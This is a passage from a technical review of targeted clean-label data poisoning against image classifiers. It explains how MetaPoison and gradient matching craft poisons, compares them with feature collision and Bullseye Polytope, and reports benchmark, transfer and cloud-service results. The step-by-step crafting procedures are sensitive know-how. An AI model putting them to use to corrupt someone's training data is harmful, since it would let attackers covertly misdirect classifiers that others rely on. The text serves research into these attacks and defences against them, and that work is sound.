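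$$\Delta \leftarrow \Delta-\eta\,\nabla_\Delta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2).$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the current weights of a surrogate, $\Delta$ is the changes to the poisons' pixels, and η is the attacker's step size. The first line simulates two ordinary training steps on clean and poisoned images. The second changes the pixels to lower the adversarial loss after those steps. A pixel affects $\theta_2$ directly through the second step and indirectly through $\theta_1$, and the gradient accounts for both.

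Poisons computed on a single surrogate fail on other networks, so MetaPoison averages the adversarial loss over 24 surrogates at different stages of training, from untrained to 23 epochs. After each update of the poisons, every surrogate trains for another epoch, and any surrogate that reaches the end of its schedule restarts from new random weights. The attacker updates the poisons 60 times.

Tests with parts of the method removed support most of these choices. The benefit of adding surrogates levelled off at about 24. Restarting the surrogates from new random weights mattered less, though the success rate still fell from 60% to 51% without it. Looking anywhere from two to nine steps ahead worked about equally well, but one step was not enough.

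Looking two training steps ahead when crafting the poisons can be enough, even though a victim takes many thousands of steps. In one test with frogs and airplanes, the poisons lowered the average adversarial loss two steps ahead from about 9 to about 4. The target changes class when this loss falls below zero, so two steps on the poisoned data did not, on average, change its class. Yet victims trained from scratch on the same poisons often misclassified the target, because small pushes in the same direction added up over the whole run.

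Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 plus a small shift in the images' colours. They trained six victims from scratch for each of ten targets. With a 1% budget, the success rate was between 40% and 90% for every network and pair of classes they tried, including 72% for a ResNet-20 with birds as targets and dogs as poisons. The success rate fell most steeply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, though a single altered dog image occasionally succeeded. They drew the poisons for each budget at random from a common set of 5,000, so at 1% the attacker computed ten times as many poisons as it used. Computing only 500 gave somewhat worse results in the case they checked.

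MetaPoison also outperformed feature collisions in fine-tuning, where collisions had worked. In a reconstruction of the 2018 experiment, it reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons and no overlay. The poisons' features did not coincide with the target's or even lie among those of the target's class. In a network trained from scratch with 50 poisons in its data, the target's features drifted towards the poison class over successive epochs. In the early layers of the trained network, the poisons lay among images of the target's class, and in the last layers the poisons and the target were together in the poison class.

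Estimates of the computation MetaPoison needs depend on what is counted. Huang and colleagues report about six hours on one graphics card for 500 poisons. They also count 5,760 passes through a network per poison, the product of two simulated steps, a factor of two for differentiating through them, 60 updates and 24 surrogates. A collision in 2018 took 12,000 passes, but each pass processed only the poison. MetaPoison's simulated steps also include the clean images, so each pass takes about as much computation as an epoch. Geiping and colleagues count epochs, include the surrogates' own training, and get roughly 8,900. That is feasible for a small network on CIFAR-10. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, they estimate over 500 days on one graphics card.

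### Imitating the gradient of a mislabelled target

Gradient matching, the attack that Geiping and colleagues published later in 2020, starts from something the attacker is not allowed to do. If the airplane itself were in the training set with the label "frog", it would add the term

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta),\,y_p\big)$$

to the training step whenever it came up in a batch, and the victim would lower the adversarial loss directly. Clean-label poisoning rules this out, but the attacker can try to alter $P$ frog pictures so that their average gradient is nearly the same:

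$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_t,\theta),y_p\big)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\Delta_i,\theta),y_p\big).$$

If this held for all the weights that the victim passes through, training on the frogs would have the same effect as training on the mislabelled airplane. But gradients change greatly in length over a training run, and no set of small alterations could match them throughout. So the attacker matches only their direction. Write $a$ for the gradient on the left, the *adversarial gradient*, and $s$ for the sum of the poisons' gradients. Each is a list with one number per weight, about 11 million for a ResNet-18. The attacker minimises

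$$\mathcal{B}(\Delta,\theta)=1-\frac{\langle a,\,s\rangle}{\|a\|\,\|s\|}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. $\mathcal{B}$ is 0 if the lists point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

The computation runs as follows:

1. The attacker trains or downloads one clean surrogate and leaves its weights unchanged from then on.
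2. The attacker picks $P$ images of the poison class and adds random changes within the pixel bound.
3. Each poison gets a random shift and crop and, half the time, a mirror flip.
4. The attacker computes the poisons' gradients on the surrogate and compares their sum with the adversarial gradient, which gives $\mathcal{B}$.
5. The attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would reduce $\mathcal{B}$, moves every value a little in that direction and clips it to the pixel bound.
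6. Steps 3 to 5 run 250 times, with smaller moves towards the end.
7. The attacker starts again from new random changes, eight times in all, and keeps the set of poisons with the lowest $\mathcal{B}$.

The restarts in step 7 help because the search can get stuck in a poor solution, and the attacker can recognise a good one without training a victim. Reducing the number of updates from 250 to 50 lowered the success rate in one test from 91.25% to 40%.

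Step 5 differentiates twice, first with respect to the weights and then with respect to the pixels. The same double derivative, $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$, appears in Koh and Liang's influence formula. Gradient matching omits that formula's factor $H^{-1}$ and uses only the direction of the next training step. It therefore accounts less well for later training, but the attacker does not have to compute $H$, which would require the victim's whole training set.

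This also explains why the attack needs relatively little computation. If every poison takes part in every update, 500 poisons, 250 updates and eight restarts require one million evaluations, which equals the number of images the victim processes in 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. Each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary training pass because of the second derivative, but the total is still far below that of 8,900 epochs.

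Matching the lengths of the gradients as well as their directions made the attack weaker on a ResNet-18. The success rate was 61.25% when the attacker minimised the squared distance between the gradients, compared with 91.25% when the attacker used the cosine, which compares only their directions. But the squared distance worked better on very narrow versions of this network.

The random crops and flips in step 3 prepare the poisons for data augmentation by the victim. A victim that shifts and mirrors its images at random rarely trains on the exact pixels that the attacker computed. Shifting and cropping are simple arithmetic on pixel values, so the attacker can include them in the computation and differentiate through them. Geiping and colleagues measured what happens without this precaution, using one surrogate, a 1% budget and ε = 16 on CIFAR-10:

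| Augmentation by the attacker | Augmentation by the victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% |
| No | Yes | 32.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 91.25% |

Using several surrogates can also make the poisons more robust, but it requires training more networks. Geiping and colleagues found that augmentation could replace an ensemble of eight surrogates.

### Whether the gradients stay aligned

The attacker aligns the gradients at one set of weights, those of a trained surrogate, but the victim network starts from different weights and passes through thousands of other sets during training. Geiping and colleagues offer a mathematical proposition and a measurement to explain why the attack can still work.

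For the proposition, write $A(\theta)$ for the adversarial loss and $T(\theta)$ for the victim's average training loss on the poisoned data. The victim takes plain gradient steps, $\theta_{k+1}=\theta_k-\alpha_k\nabla T(\theta_k)$. Assume that when the weights move by some distance, the gradient of $A$ changes by at most κ times that distance. If $\gamma_k$ is the angle between the two gradients at step $k$, then

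$$A(\theta_{k+1})\;\leq\; A(\theta_k)\;-\;\alpha_k\,\|\nabla A\|\,\|\nabla T\|\cos\gamma_k\;+\;\kappa\,\alpha_k^2\,\|\nabla T\|^2 .$$

The term with the cosine is the gain if $A$ falls at a constant rate along the step. The last term limits how much of this gain the curvature of $A$ can cancel. The adversarial loss is therefore certain to fall if

$$\alpha_k\,\kappa \;<\; \frac{\|\nabla A\|}{\|\nabla T\|}\cos\gamma_k .$$

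(This ratio is upside down in the paper's proposition, but the proof gives it in this form.) If the gradients point in broadly the same direction and the steps are small enough, a victim trained only to lower its training loss also lowers the adversarial loss.

According to the proposition, if the cosine also stays above some fixed positive number from some step onwards, the gradient of $A$ tends to zero, so the victim ends up at a stationary point of the adversarial loss. This does not follow from the stated conditions, as a counterexample with one weight shows. Let $T=\theta^2/2$ and $A=(\theta+1)^2/2$, and start at θ = 1 with a step size of 0.1. Both gradients are positive throughout, so the cosine is always 1, and $A$ falls at every step. But each step multiplies θ by 0.9, so training converges to θ = 0. There, the gradient of $A$ is 1, and $A$ is 0.5, above its minimum of 0 at θ = −1.

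The training loss flattens out before the adversarial loss reaches its minimum. The same can happen in a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, because its training gradient shrinks towards zero. Alignment therefore lowers the adversarial loss, but not necessarily by enough to change the target's predicted class.

The condition on the cosine is also hard to meet. If the attacker could ignore the pixel bound and turn a poison into a copy of the target, the condition would hold at all weights, because identical images with the same label have the same gradient in any network. With the pixel bound, how much of this alignment remains can only be determined by measuring it.

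Geiping and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data. At each batch they computed the cosine between the batch's gradient and the adversarial gradient, then averaged these values over each epoch. The averages were positive for both networks early in training. They stayed positive to the end on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data, as one would expect, because training on ordinary airplanes keeps pushing the target away from "frog".

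This supports the idea behind the attack, but it is weaker than what the proposition assumes. Most of Geiping and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests used a 1% budget and batches of 128 images, so a batch contained 1.28 poisons on average, and more than a quarter of batches contained none. The average over an epoch can be positive even though many single steps raise the adversarial loss. The victim networks were also trained with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, whereas the proposition covers only plain gradient steps on the whole training set.

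### Feature collision as a special case

Gradient matching may look unrelated to collisions, but for a single poison and a linear last layer, feature collision turns out to be one way of achieving it. Let $p(x)$ be the list of class probabilities for an image, and $e$ the list with 1 for "frog" and 0 for every other class. Leaving out the constant terms, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the last layer's weights $W$, under the label "frog", is

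$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L}(x)=\big(p(x)-e\big)\,\phi(x)^{\top}.$$

This is a table with a row for each class and a column for each feature. Every entry is the error on one class times the value of one feature. To get the inner product of the target's table and the poison's table, one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum factorises into the inner product of the errors times the inner product of the features, and so do the lengths. The cosine therefore splits into a feature part and an error part:

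$$\cos\big(\nabla_W\mathcal{L}(x_t),\nabla_W\mathcal{L}(x_p)\big)=\underbrace{\cos\big(\phi(x_t),\phi(x_p)\big)}_{\text{features}}\;\times\;\underbrace{\cos\big(p(x_t)-e,\;p(x_p)-e\big)}_{\text{errors}}.$$

The error part is never below one half, because only the entry for "frog" is negative in both lists. It equals one half if the classifier is certain that the target is an airplane and that the poison is, say, a bird. With only two classes, the error part is always 1.

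If the poison collides perfectly with the target, the feature part is 1, and the error part is also 1 because the last layer gives both images the same probabilities. In the two-feature example, with the target at (−1, 2) and the poison at (−0.9, 2), the cosine between their features is 0.999. Matching the last layer's gradient requires slightly less than a collision, because the poison's features only need to point in the same direction as the target's and can differ in length.

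Bullseye Polytope can also be understood as gradient matching. If several poisons have the same errors as the target, their gradients add up to those errors times the sum of their features. This total points in the same direction as the target's gradient when the average of the poisons' features equals the target's features.

In a network that trains all its layers, the gradient also has entries for the earlier ones. For a fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input, the same split applies. The layer's inputs take the place of the features, and the error signal passed back from later layers takes the place of the errors. The inner products of all the layers then add up. (Convolutional filters process many patches of an image, so their gradients do not split so neatly.)

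If a poison matches the target only in its final features, its gradient can match the target's perfectly in the last layer but point in a different direction in the early layers. In the 2018 experiment, changes in those early layers moved the poison's features back to those of the frogs. Gradient matching computes the cosine similarity over the gradients of all layers, so the attacker accounts for these changes when computing the poisons.

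### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

To find out how much the objective matters, Geiping and colleagues replaced their cosine objective with that of feature collision or Bullseye Polytope and kept the rest of their procedure, including augmentation and the single surrogate. They ran MetaPoison with its original code. The budget was 1%. Each figure comes from ten random combinations of target, poison class and base images, with eight victims trained from scratch per combination.

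| Attack | ResNet-18, ε = 16 | Network with six layers, ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 90% | 86.25% |
| MetaPoison | 42.5% | 35% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 3.75% | 78.75% |
| Feature collision | 1.25% | 52.5% |

On the ResNet-18, gradient matching succeeded with 72 of 80 victims, Bullseye Polytope with three and feature collision with one. The gap is large enough that the small number of targets hardly matters. On the smaller network, the collision methods worked surprisingly well. This may be because it has fewer layers that can adapt or because the pixel bound was twice as large, but the experiment changed both at once, so the cause is unclear.

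The comparison with MetaPoison is less reliable. Its developers had tuned it for ε = 8 plus a colour shift, but Geiping and colleagues left out the colour shift. Its figure for the six-layer network comes from a run at ε = 16 because MetaPoison did worse at the larger bound. With ten targets, the 42.5% also has a standard error of about eight percentage points. Gradient matching was still clearly better under these conditions, and it needed much less computation.

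A bound of ε = 16 is also generous to the attacker. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, gradient matching with one surrogate succeeded against a ResNet-18 in 45% of trials at ε = 8.

ImageNet has over a million training images in 1,000 classes. An attacker can download a pre-trained network for free and use it as the surrogate instead of training one. Geiping and colleagues computed the poisons in less than four hours on one graphics card. With a budget of 0.05% and ε = 8, the attack succeeded in 80% of cases against a ResNet-18 trained from random starting weights. This was the first demonstration of targeted clean-label poisoning on the full ImageNet with networks trained from scratch.

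The 80% comes from ten cases with one victim each, so the attack succeeded in eight of ten training runs. If the true rate were 50%, eight or more successes would still occur about once in 18 such experiments.

A budget of 0.05% lets the attacker alter about half of the training images in one class, such as Labrador retrievers, because all poisons come from the same class and each class makes up 0.1% of a balanced dataset with 1,000 classes. Geiping and colleagues also tested budgets of 0.1%, which is nearly the entire class, and 0.01%, about a tenth of it. An attacker who contributes a few pictures to a large collection is closer to the 0.01% budget.

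### Attacks since 2021

Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, tried to make gradient matching work with fewer poisons. They call it the standard method for clean-label attacks but say it needs several hundred poisons to move one CIFAR-10 target reliably, even at ε = 16. They generate the base images, which earlier attackers chose at random, with a *diffusion model*, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time.

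At each stage, a classifier steers the picture towards the poison class, and a weak additional push lowers the gradient-matching loss. The resulting image still looks like a frog but is already close to an effective poison. The attacker then runs ordinary gradient matching from this starting point and uses only the poisons with the lowest loss. Souri and colleagues report much higher success rates than earlier attacks achieved at very small budgets. They also report a study with human raters in which the images kept their correct labels.

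The pixel bound ε means less in this attack because it limits the poison's distance from the generated image, not from a real photograph, and the generated images already share some of the target's colours. The human check therefore matters more than ε. The attacker must also get new images into the training set, whereas in Geiping and colleagues' experiments the poisons replaced images already there.

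No attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to have replaced gradient matching for networks trained from scratch, but two newer methods revive approaches that researchers had set aside in 2020 because they required too much computation.

One approach is to differentiate through the entire training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduces an algorithm that makes this feasible and applies it to poisoning. After every update of the poisons, the attacker trains a new network from random weights on newly shuffled data, which prevents the poisons from being tuned to a single run. The attack aims to lower the victim's overall accuracy. Optimizing the adversarial loss instead would make the attack targeted and remove the need for MetaPoison's two-step lookahead, but each update of the poisons would still require at least a full training run.

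The other is the influence function. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation of $H^{-1}$ that is practical for whole networks. It selects the 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images whose influence on the target is most useful, alters them slightly and continues training. In 2,000 experiments, one for each pairing of 200 test images with the ten classes, poisoning raised the rate at which the network assigned the image to the chosen class from 10% to 37%.

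The 10% is guaranteed, because one of the ten classes is always the one the network already predicts. Without those 200 cases, and assuming that none of them changed, the attack succeeded in 547 of 1,800, or about 30%, which is notable for a budget of 0.2%. However, the network had trained on clean data for nine of its ten epochs, and only the last epoch used the poisons. The attacker knew the weights at the start of that epoch, which makes the task much easier than poisoning a network from scratch.

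Rosser and colleagues compared their method with random noise and with inserting the mislabelled target, but not with gradient matching. The effect carried over only weakly to a different architecture. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that the method has reliable effects only on images, and that its effects on transformers and language models fade with longer training. If the effects also fade on image classifiers, a victim who trains from scratch would be much harder to attack this way than we would expect from the 30% result.

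## How the victim's training setup changes the success rate

Researchers who publish a poisoning attack usually also choose the victim's network, training procedure and data. Each team has chosen differently, so the published success rates are hard to compare. In 2021, Schwarzschild and colleagues varied parts of each setup for the attacks they had rebuilt, to find out what success depended on. They ran 100 trials for most conditions, so the standard error of those success rates is at most five percentage points.

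Feature collision and Convex Polytope were originally tested in very different setups. For feature collision, the victim was a variant of AlexNet pre-trained on CIFAR-10. All its layers were then trained for 20 more epochs on CIFAR-10 images that included 50 poisons with a 30% overlay of the target. For Convex Polytope, the victim was a ResNet-18, also pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Only its last layer was retrained, on 500 CIFAR-10 images that included five poisons with ε = 25.5. In both cases, the attacker computed the poisons on the victim's own pre-trained network.

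| Setup | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92% | 88% |
| Augmentation, Adam optimiser | 42% | 37% |
| Augmentation, SGD optimiser | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as victim | 4% | 88% (as before) |
| ε = 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Pre-training on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |

### Augmentation and the optimiser

Neither original setup used augmentation, although it is standard practice. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added augmentation and routine rescaling of pixel values to the pre-training, both success rates fell by at least half.

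In the gradient-matching tests, augmentation weakened the attack by shifting and mirroring the poisons. Here the change was to the pre-training, before any poison entered the training set, so at least part of the effect probably comes from the network itself. A network that has learned to treat shifted copies of a picture alike may respond less to the fine pixel patterns that make a poison work. Augmentation also raised test accuracy, from 74% to 82% for the AlexNet variant and from 87% to 95% for a ResNet-18.

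The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for all weights, whereas Adam, which the original experiments used, adapts the step for each weight. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Their figures support this for Convex Polytope, which fell from 37% to 12% when SGD replaced Adam. Feature collision rose from 42% to 51%, a difference small enough to be chance. (For Convex Polytope with SGD, the paper's main text gives 19.09% and its appendix 12%. A hundred trials can only produce whole percentages, so 12% is more likely to be the result of the experiment described.)

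MetaPoison is less affected when the victim's training procedure differs from the one the attacker assumed. In 2020, Huang and colleagues computed poisons for one step size and one batch size, without augmentation, then varied all three when training the victims. They trained 30 victims for each of ten target birds. Augmentation and large changes in step size or batch size lowered the success rate only moderately. The variety of MetaPoison's surrogates may explain this.

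### Architecture and pixel bound

Feature collision almost stopped working when a ResNet-18 replaced the AlexNet variant, which few people would choose for a real application. In this setup the victim trains all its layers, and a deeper network has more layers that can correct the poisons' features. Geiping and colleagues found a similar gap between a six-layer network and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, although the pixel bounds also differed.

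The original attacks also allowed large and sometimes obvious changes to the images. Feature collision had no hard limit on these changes and relied on overlaying the target at 30% opacity. Its success rate fell to 7% under the standard bound of ε = 8. That bound permits an opacity of only about 3% if the two images differ as much as possible.

Convex Polytope still succeeded in 80% of trials at ε = 8, a drop of eight points that could be due to chance. Small alterations are often enough when the attacker knows the feature extractor and it stays fixed, as in the dog-and-fish experiment. The pixel bound matters much more when the features can change during training or the attacker has to guess them.

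### Pre-training on separate data

In both original setups, the victim had already trained on clean versions of the same images before the attacker added the poisons. Schwarzschild and colleagues point out that, for feature collision, this amounts to letting the attacker alter the training set only for the last few epochs. Someone who downloads a pre-trained network usually trains it on new images, often of new classes.

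To imitate this, they pre-trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-100 and then trained them on CIFAR-10. Convex Polytope's success rate rose to 100%, while feature collision's fell from 92% to 16%. They infer that properly separated data may make most attacks less effective. But feature collision's victim architecture also changed, from AlexNet to ResNet-18. Feature collision succeeded only 4% of the time on a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, so by that comparison separate data helped both attacks.

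A likely reason is that a network trained on CIFAR-10 has learned to separate those ten classes. Its features place the target among many images of its own class, far from the poison class. A network trained on other classes separates them less well. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' tests, ResNet-18s with CIFAR-100 features and a last layer trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images reached about 80% test accuracy, compared with 95% for networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. With weaker separation, the target starts closer to a boundary, and fewer clean images keep it on the correct side.

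### Why a budget of 1% can mean different things

Papers usually give the poison budget as a percentage of the training set, as if an attack with a 1% budget were equally hard on any dataset. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested this assumption on CIFAR-10 by keeping the budget at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to the full 50,000. They otherwise kept each attack's original setup. Most of the success rates they measured have a standard error of five to seven percentage points.

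| Training images | Poisons | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 46% | 100% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 67% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 72% | 82% |
| 20,000 | 200 | 76% | 76% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 78% | 26% |

At the same reported budget of 1%, Convex Polytope would look far better than the other attack in a comparison on 500 images, but far worse in one on 50,000.

The decline of Convex Polytope is consistent with its mathematical guarantee, which requires the victim to fit every poison. With 512 features, the last layer can usually do this when there are 500 training images, but may not when there are 50,000. The larger training set also has about a hundred times as many clean images of the target's own class surrounding the target.

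Feature collision has to change the whole network, and a larger dataset gives it more opportunities to do so. A victim training for 20 epochs in batches of 128 takes about 80 steps on 500 images and about 7,800 on 50,000. The poisons contribute to the gradient 100 times in the smaller run and 10,000 times in the larger. The larger set of poisons also comes from more varied base images, and the attack already depended on that variety in 2018.

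These explanations are plausible, but the experiment did not distinguish between them. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated it with both attacks on the same frozen CIFAR-100 extractor at ε = 8, feature collision's success rate varied between 2% and 23% with no clear trend. Convex Polytope's success rate rose from 19% with five poisons to 33% with 25, then fell to 4% with 500.

The opposite test keeps the dataset at 2,500 images and adds poisons. The success rate of feature collision against a known extractor then rose from 22% with 25 poisons to 59% with 100 and 93% with 250. But the dataset had only 250 images per class, so with 250 poisons, every image in the poison class was a poison. This is not clear from a budget stated as 10% of the dataset. Comparing two experiments requires at least the number of poisons, the size of the training set and the share of the poison class that the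 attacker controls.

### Scores under common conditions

Schwarzschild and colleagues used these lessons to build a benchmark in which every attack gets the same targets, base images and pixel bound of ε = 8. Victims train with SGD and augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the attacker places 25 poisons among 2,500 images in the fixed-extractor test and 500 among 50,000 in the from-scratch test. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and 100,000 training images, the attacker has 250 poisons. The "unknown" columns give averages over two architectures that the attacker did not use to compute the poisons.

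| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, known extractor | Tiny ImageNet, unknown | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26% | – | – | 32% |

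(For the known CIFAR-10 extractor, the appendix gives lower figures for feature collision and Convex Polytope, 16% and 24%. The order of the attacks stays the same.)

Bullseye Polytope failed almost completely on CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch but succeeded in 11 of 25 trials on Tiny ImageNet. Gradient matching succeeded in eight, a difference too small to show which attack is better. Bullseye Polytope may have done better on Tiny ImageNet because both the attacker and the victim used VGG16, which lacks the shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past it in a ResNet. The 200 classes may also have helped, since a classifier with a test accuracy of about 59% leaves many targets near a decision boundary.

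### Architectures the attacker has not used

The 26% for gradient matching on CIFAR-10 is an average over three kinds of victim, while the attacker computed the poisons on a ResNet-18. Geiping and colleagues ran the same benchmark and also tried several surrogates:

| Surrogates | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Four ResNet-18s | 55% | 37% | 7% |
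| Two of each architecture | 49% | 38% | 35% |

(With one surrogate, Schwarzschild and colleagues obtained the same rates for ResNet-18 and VGG11 but only 25% for MobileNet-V2.)

If the victim uses a different architecture from the surrogate, the gradients align only to the extent that the two networks respond similarly to the same pixel patterns. Geiping and colleagues call MobileNet-V2 similar to ResNet-18, and both use shortcut connections, which VGG11 lacks.

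Adding more ResNet-18s to the surrogates did not help against VGG11, but including two VGG11s raised the success rate from 8% to 35% without lowering it on the other victims. The attacker had then already used VGG11, though with different weights, so the 35% does not measure success against an unfamiliar architecture. An attacker who is unsure which of several common networks the victim will use can therefore prepare for all of them with one set of poisons. If the victim trains an unusual network, the success rate should still be closer to 8%.

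Variety among the surrogates also helps feature collision. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' test with a fixed feature extractor and 100 poisons, using several surrogate architectures raised the success rate from 5% to 33% on victims that differed from the attacker's original surrogate. The success rate on the original surrogate fell from 59% to 40%, since the attacker could no longer tailor the poisons to that network alone.

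Transfer also depends on which architecture is the surrogate and which is the victim. Huang and colleagues found in 2020 that MetaPoison's poisons from a ResNet-20 worked on other architectures more than 70% of the time, but poisons from a VGG13 did much worse on a ResNet-20. They suggest that *batch normalisation*, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over the current batch, may keep the poisons from fitting the surrogate too closely. The ResNet-20 had it and the VGG13 did not. Whether or not this explanation is correct, an attacker can find a surrogate whose poisons transfer well by testing a few against each other.

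### Tests on a commercial training service

In 2020, Geiping and colleagues tested gradient matching against Google Cloud AutoML, which trained a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the architecture or training procedure. They uploaded just under 950,000 ImageNet pictures, at most 950 per class, with poisons computed on an ordinary ResNet-18. The poisons were images of Labradors, and the target was a photograph of an otter.

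The service trained five classifiers on the poisoned data. "Labrador retriever" was among the five most probable labels for the otter image in all five, but ranked first in only one, so by the usual definition the attack succeeded once in five runs. With so few runs, the true success rate for this target could be anywhere from about 1% to 70%, and results for one target are weak evidence about others. The label's place in the top five of 1,000 every time suggests that the poisons had an effect, though a dog is a more natural guess for an otter than most other labels, even without poisoning.

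Other conditions also favoured the attacker. The attacker used ε = 32, four times the standard bound, because the attack on the service required larger changes than attacks on known architectures. The 0.1% budget was enough to poison nearly every Labrador image in the upload.

An earlier test by Huang and colleagues used more targets. They uploaded CIFAR-10 with dog images that MetaPoison had altered using a ResNet-20, and had the service train two classifiers for each of ten target bird images. With a budget of 0.5%, the success rate was above 15%. It was 72% when the victim was also a ResNet-20, but that attack had a budget of 1%, which accounts for some of the difference. Both tests show that targeted poisoning could work on a commercial system in 2020, but much less often than in the laboratory.

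### Re-tests in 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies have run the older attacks again, on ResNet-18 and VGG networks. These designs date from 2014 and 2015, so the tests do not cover modern vision transformers. Han and colleagues (2026) followed the 2021 benchmark's protocol but used 500 poisons in every CIFAR-10 test and ran 20 trials per setting. Without a defence, the success rates on a ResNet-18 were:

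| Pixel bound ε | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope | Gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 100% | 75% |
| 16 | 25% | 100% | 95% |
| 22 | 35% | 95% | 100% |

The feature collision and Bullseye Polytope attacks had access to the victim's feature extractor, while the victims in the gradient-matching tests trained from scratch for 200 epochs. Larger pixel changes raised the success rates of feature collision and gradient matching, but Bullseye Polytope's success rate was already almost as high as it could be.

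The 75% for gradient matching is much higher than the 45% from 2021, even though both experiments used 500 poisons, ε = 8 and a ResNet-18. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Xu and colleagues also report a high success rate for gradient matching, averaging 79% with a 1% budget across 900 pairings of a target airplane with a poison class. Their victims trained for only 40 epochs, but this is probably not the main reason for the high rate, because Han and colleagues trained for longer and got a similar one. The choice of targets could matter more, because success varies widely between images.

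For Bullseye Polytope, the comparison with 2021 is less direct because Han and colleagues' victims reached a test accuracy of about 95%, compared with about 80% in the old fixed-extractor benchmark, and their attacker had 20 times as many poisons. On Tiny ImageNet, where the victim was again a VGG-16 trained from scratch and the attacker had 250 poisons at ε = 8, the attack succeeded in six of 20 trials. This is compatible with Schwarzschild and colleagues' result of 11 of 25 five years earlier.

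## Which targets can be moved, and how far the effect extends

Even when the victim's setup stays the same, some targets are much easier to move into the poison class than others. In 2018, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 overlaid poison frogs in an attack that succeeded 53% of the time for randomly chosen airplanes. The success rate was 70% for the 50 airplanes that the clean network classified correctly but with the lowest probability.

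They give two reasons why such targets should be easier. An outlier has few training images of its own class nearby, so the boundary can shift there without reducing accuracy much. A target near the boundary needs only a small shift. A low probability mainly indicates that a target is near the boundary, so the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. The difference is also uncertain. If the 53% comes from the 30 trials they ran per setting, it means 16 successes out of 30, compared with 35 out of 50. If the two groups were equally easy, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven.

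### What an average success rate hides

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Samples Are Equal*, measured the variation on a larger scale. They used gradient matching to push each of the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set into each of the nine other classes, and trained eight ResNet-18s from scratch for each of the 900 pairs of target and poison class. The average success rate was 78.94%, but the attack succeeded in all eight runs for 58.67% of the pairs and in three or fewer for 17.44%.

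Random variation between runs can't produce this spread, so the average describes few of the pairs well. If every pair had the same 79% chance of success, only about 15% of pairs would succeed in all eight runs, and about 1% would succeed in three or fewer.

Xu and colleagues don't state a pixel bound. They take their attacks from Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark, which sets ε = 8. A larger bound would help explain their high average, but because it would apply to all targets, it could not by itself explain the differences between targets.

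To predict which targets are easy, Xu and colleagues train networks on clean data and check after each epoch whether the network classifies the target correctly. The share of correct answers over $M$ training runs of $N$ epochs is the target's *ergodic prediction accuracy* (EPA):

$$\text{EPA}=\frac{\sum_{m,n} c_{m,n}}{M\times N}.$$

Here $c_{m,n}$ is 1 if the network from run $m$ classifies the target correctly after epoch $n$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two networks train for five epochs each. If the first classifies an airplane correctly after three of its epochs and the second after all five, the airplane's EPA is 8/10. An image that networks learn late has a lower EPA than one they classify correctly from the start, even if the finished networks classify both correctly.

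For each CIFAR-10 class, Xu and colleagues attacked the 50 test images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest. They tried all nine poison classes on each image, with eight victim networks per pair of image and poison class, for a total of 72,000 networks. Among airplanes, the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time in the high-EPA group and 93.83% in the low-EPA group. One car with an EPA of 0.9988 was classified as the poison class in 22% of runs, another with 0.6775 in 90%, and a third with 0.0275 in 99%.

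### How much of the success the poisons cause

The third car shows a problem with the comparison, because clean networks already misclassified it after 97% of epochs. An attacker gains little by causing an error that the network already makes. Worse, if the clean network already assigns the car to the poison class, the attack counts as a success even if the poisons do nothing.

Such images probably make up most of the low-EPA groups. Clean networks classified 85.73% of dogs correctly, so they misclassified about 143 of the 1,000 dogs in the test set. The 50 dogs with the lowest EPA are likely to be among those.

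Still, these existing errors can explain only a small part of the gap for airplanes. A network gives each image one label, so without poisoning a target can fall into at most one of the nine poison classes per run. The "success rate" without poisoning is therefore at most one ninth, or 11%, averaged over the nine classes. Subtracting the full 11 points from the rate for low-EPA airplanes leaves about 83%, still far above 47%.

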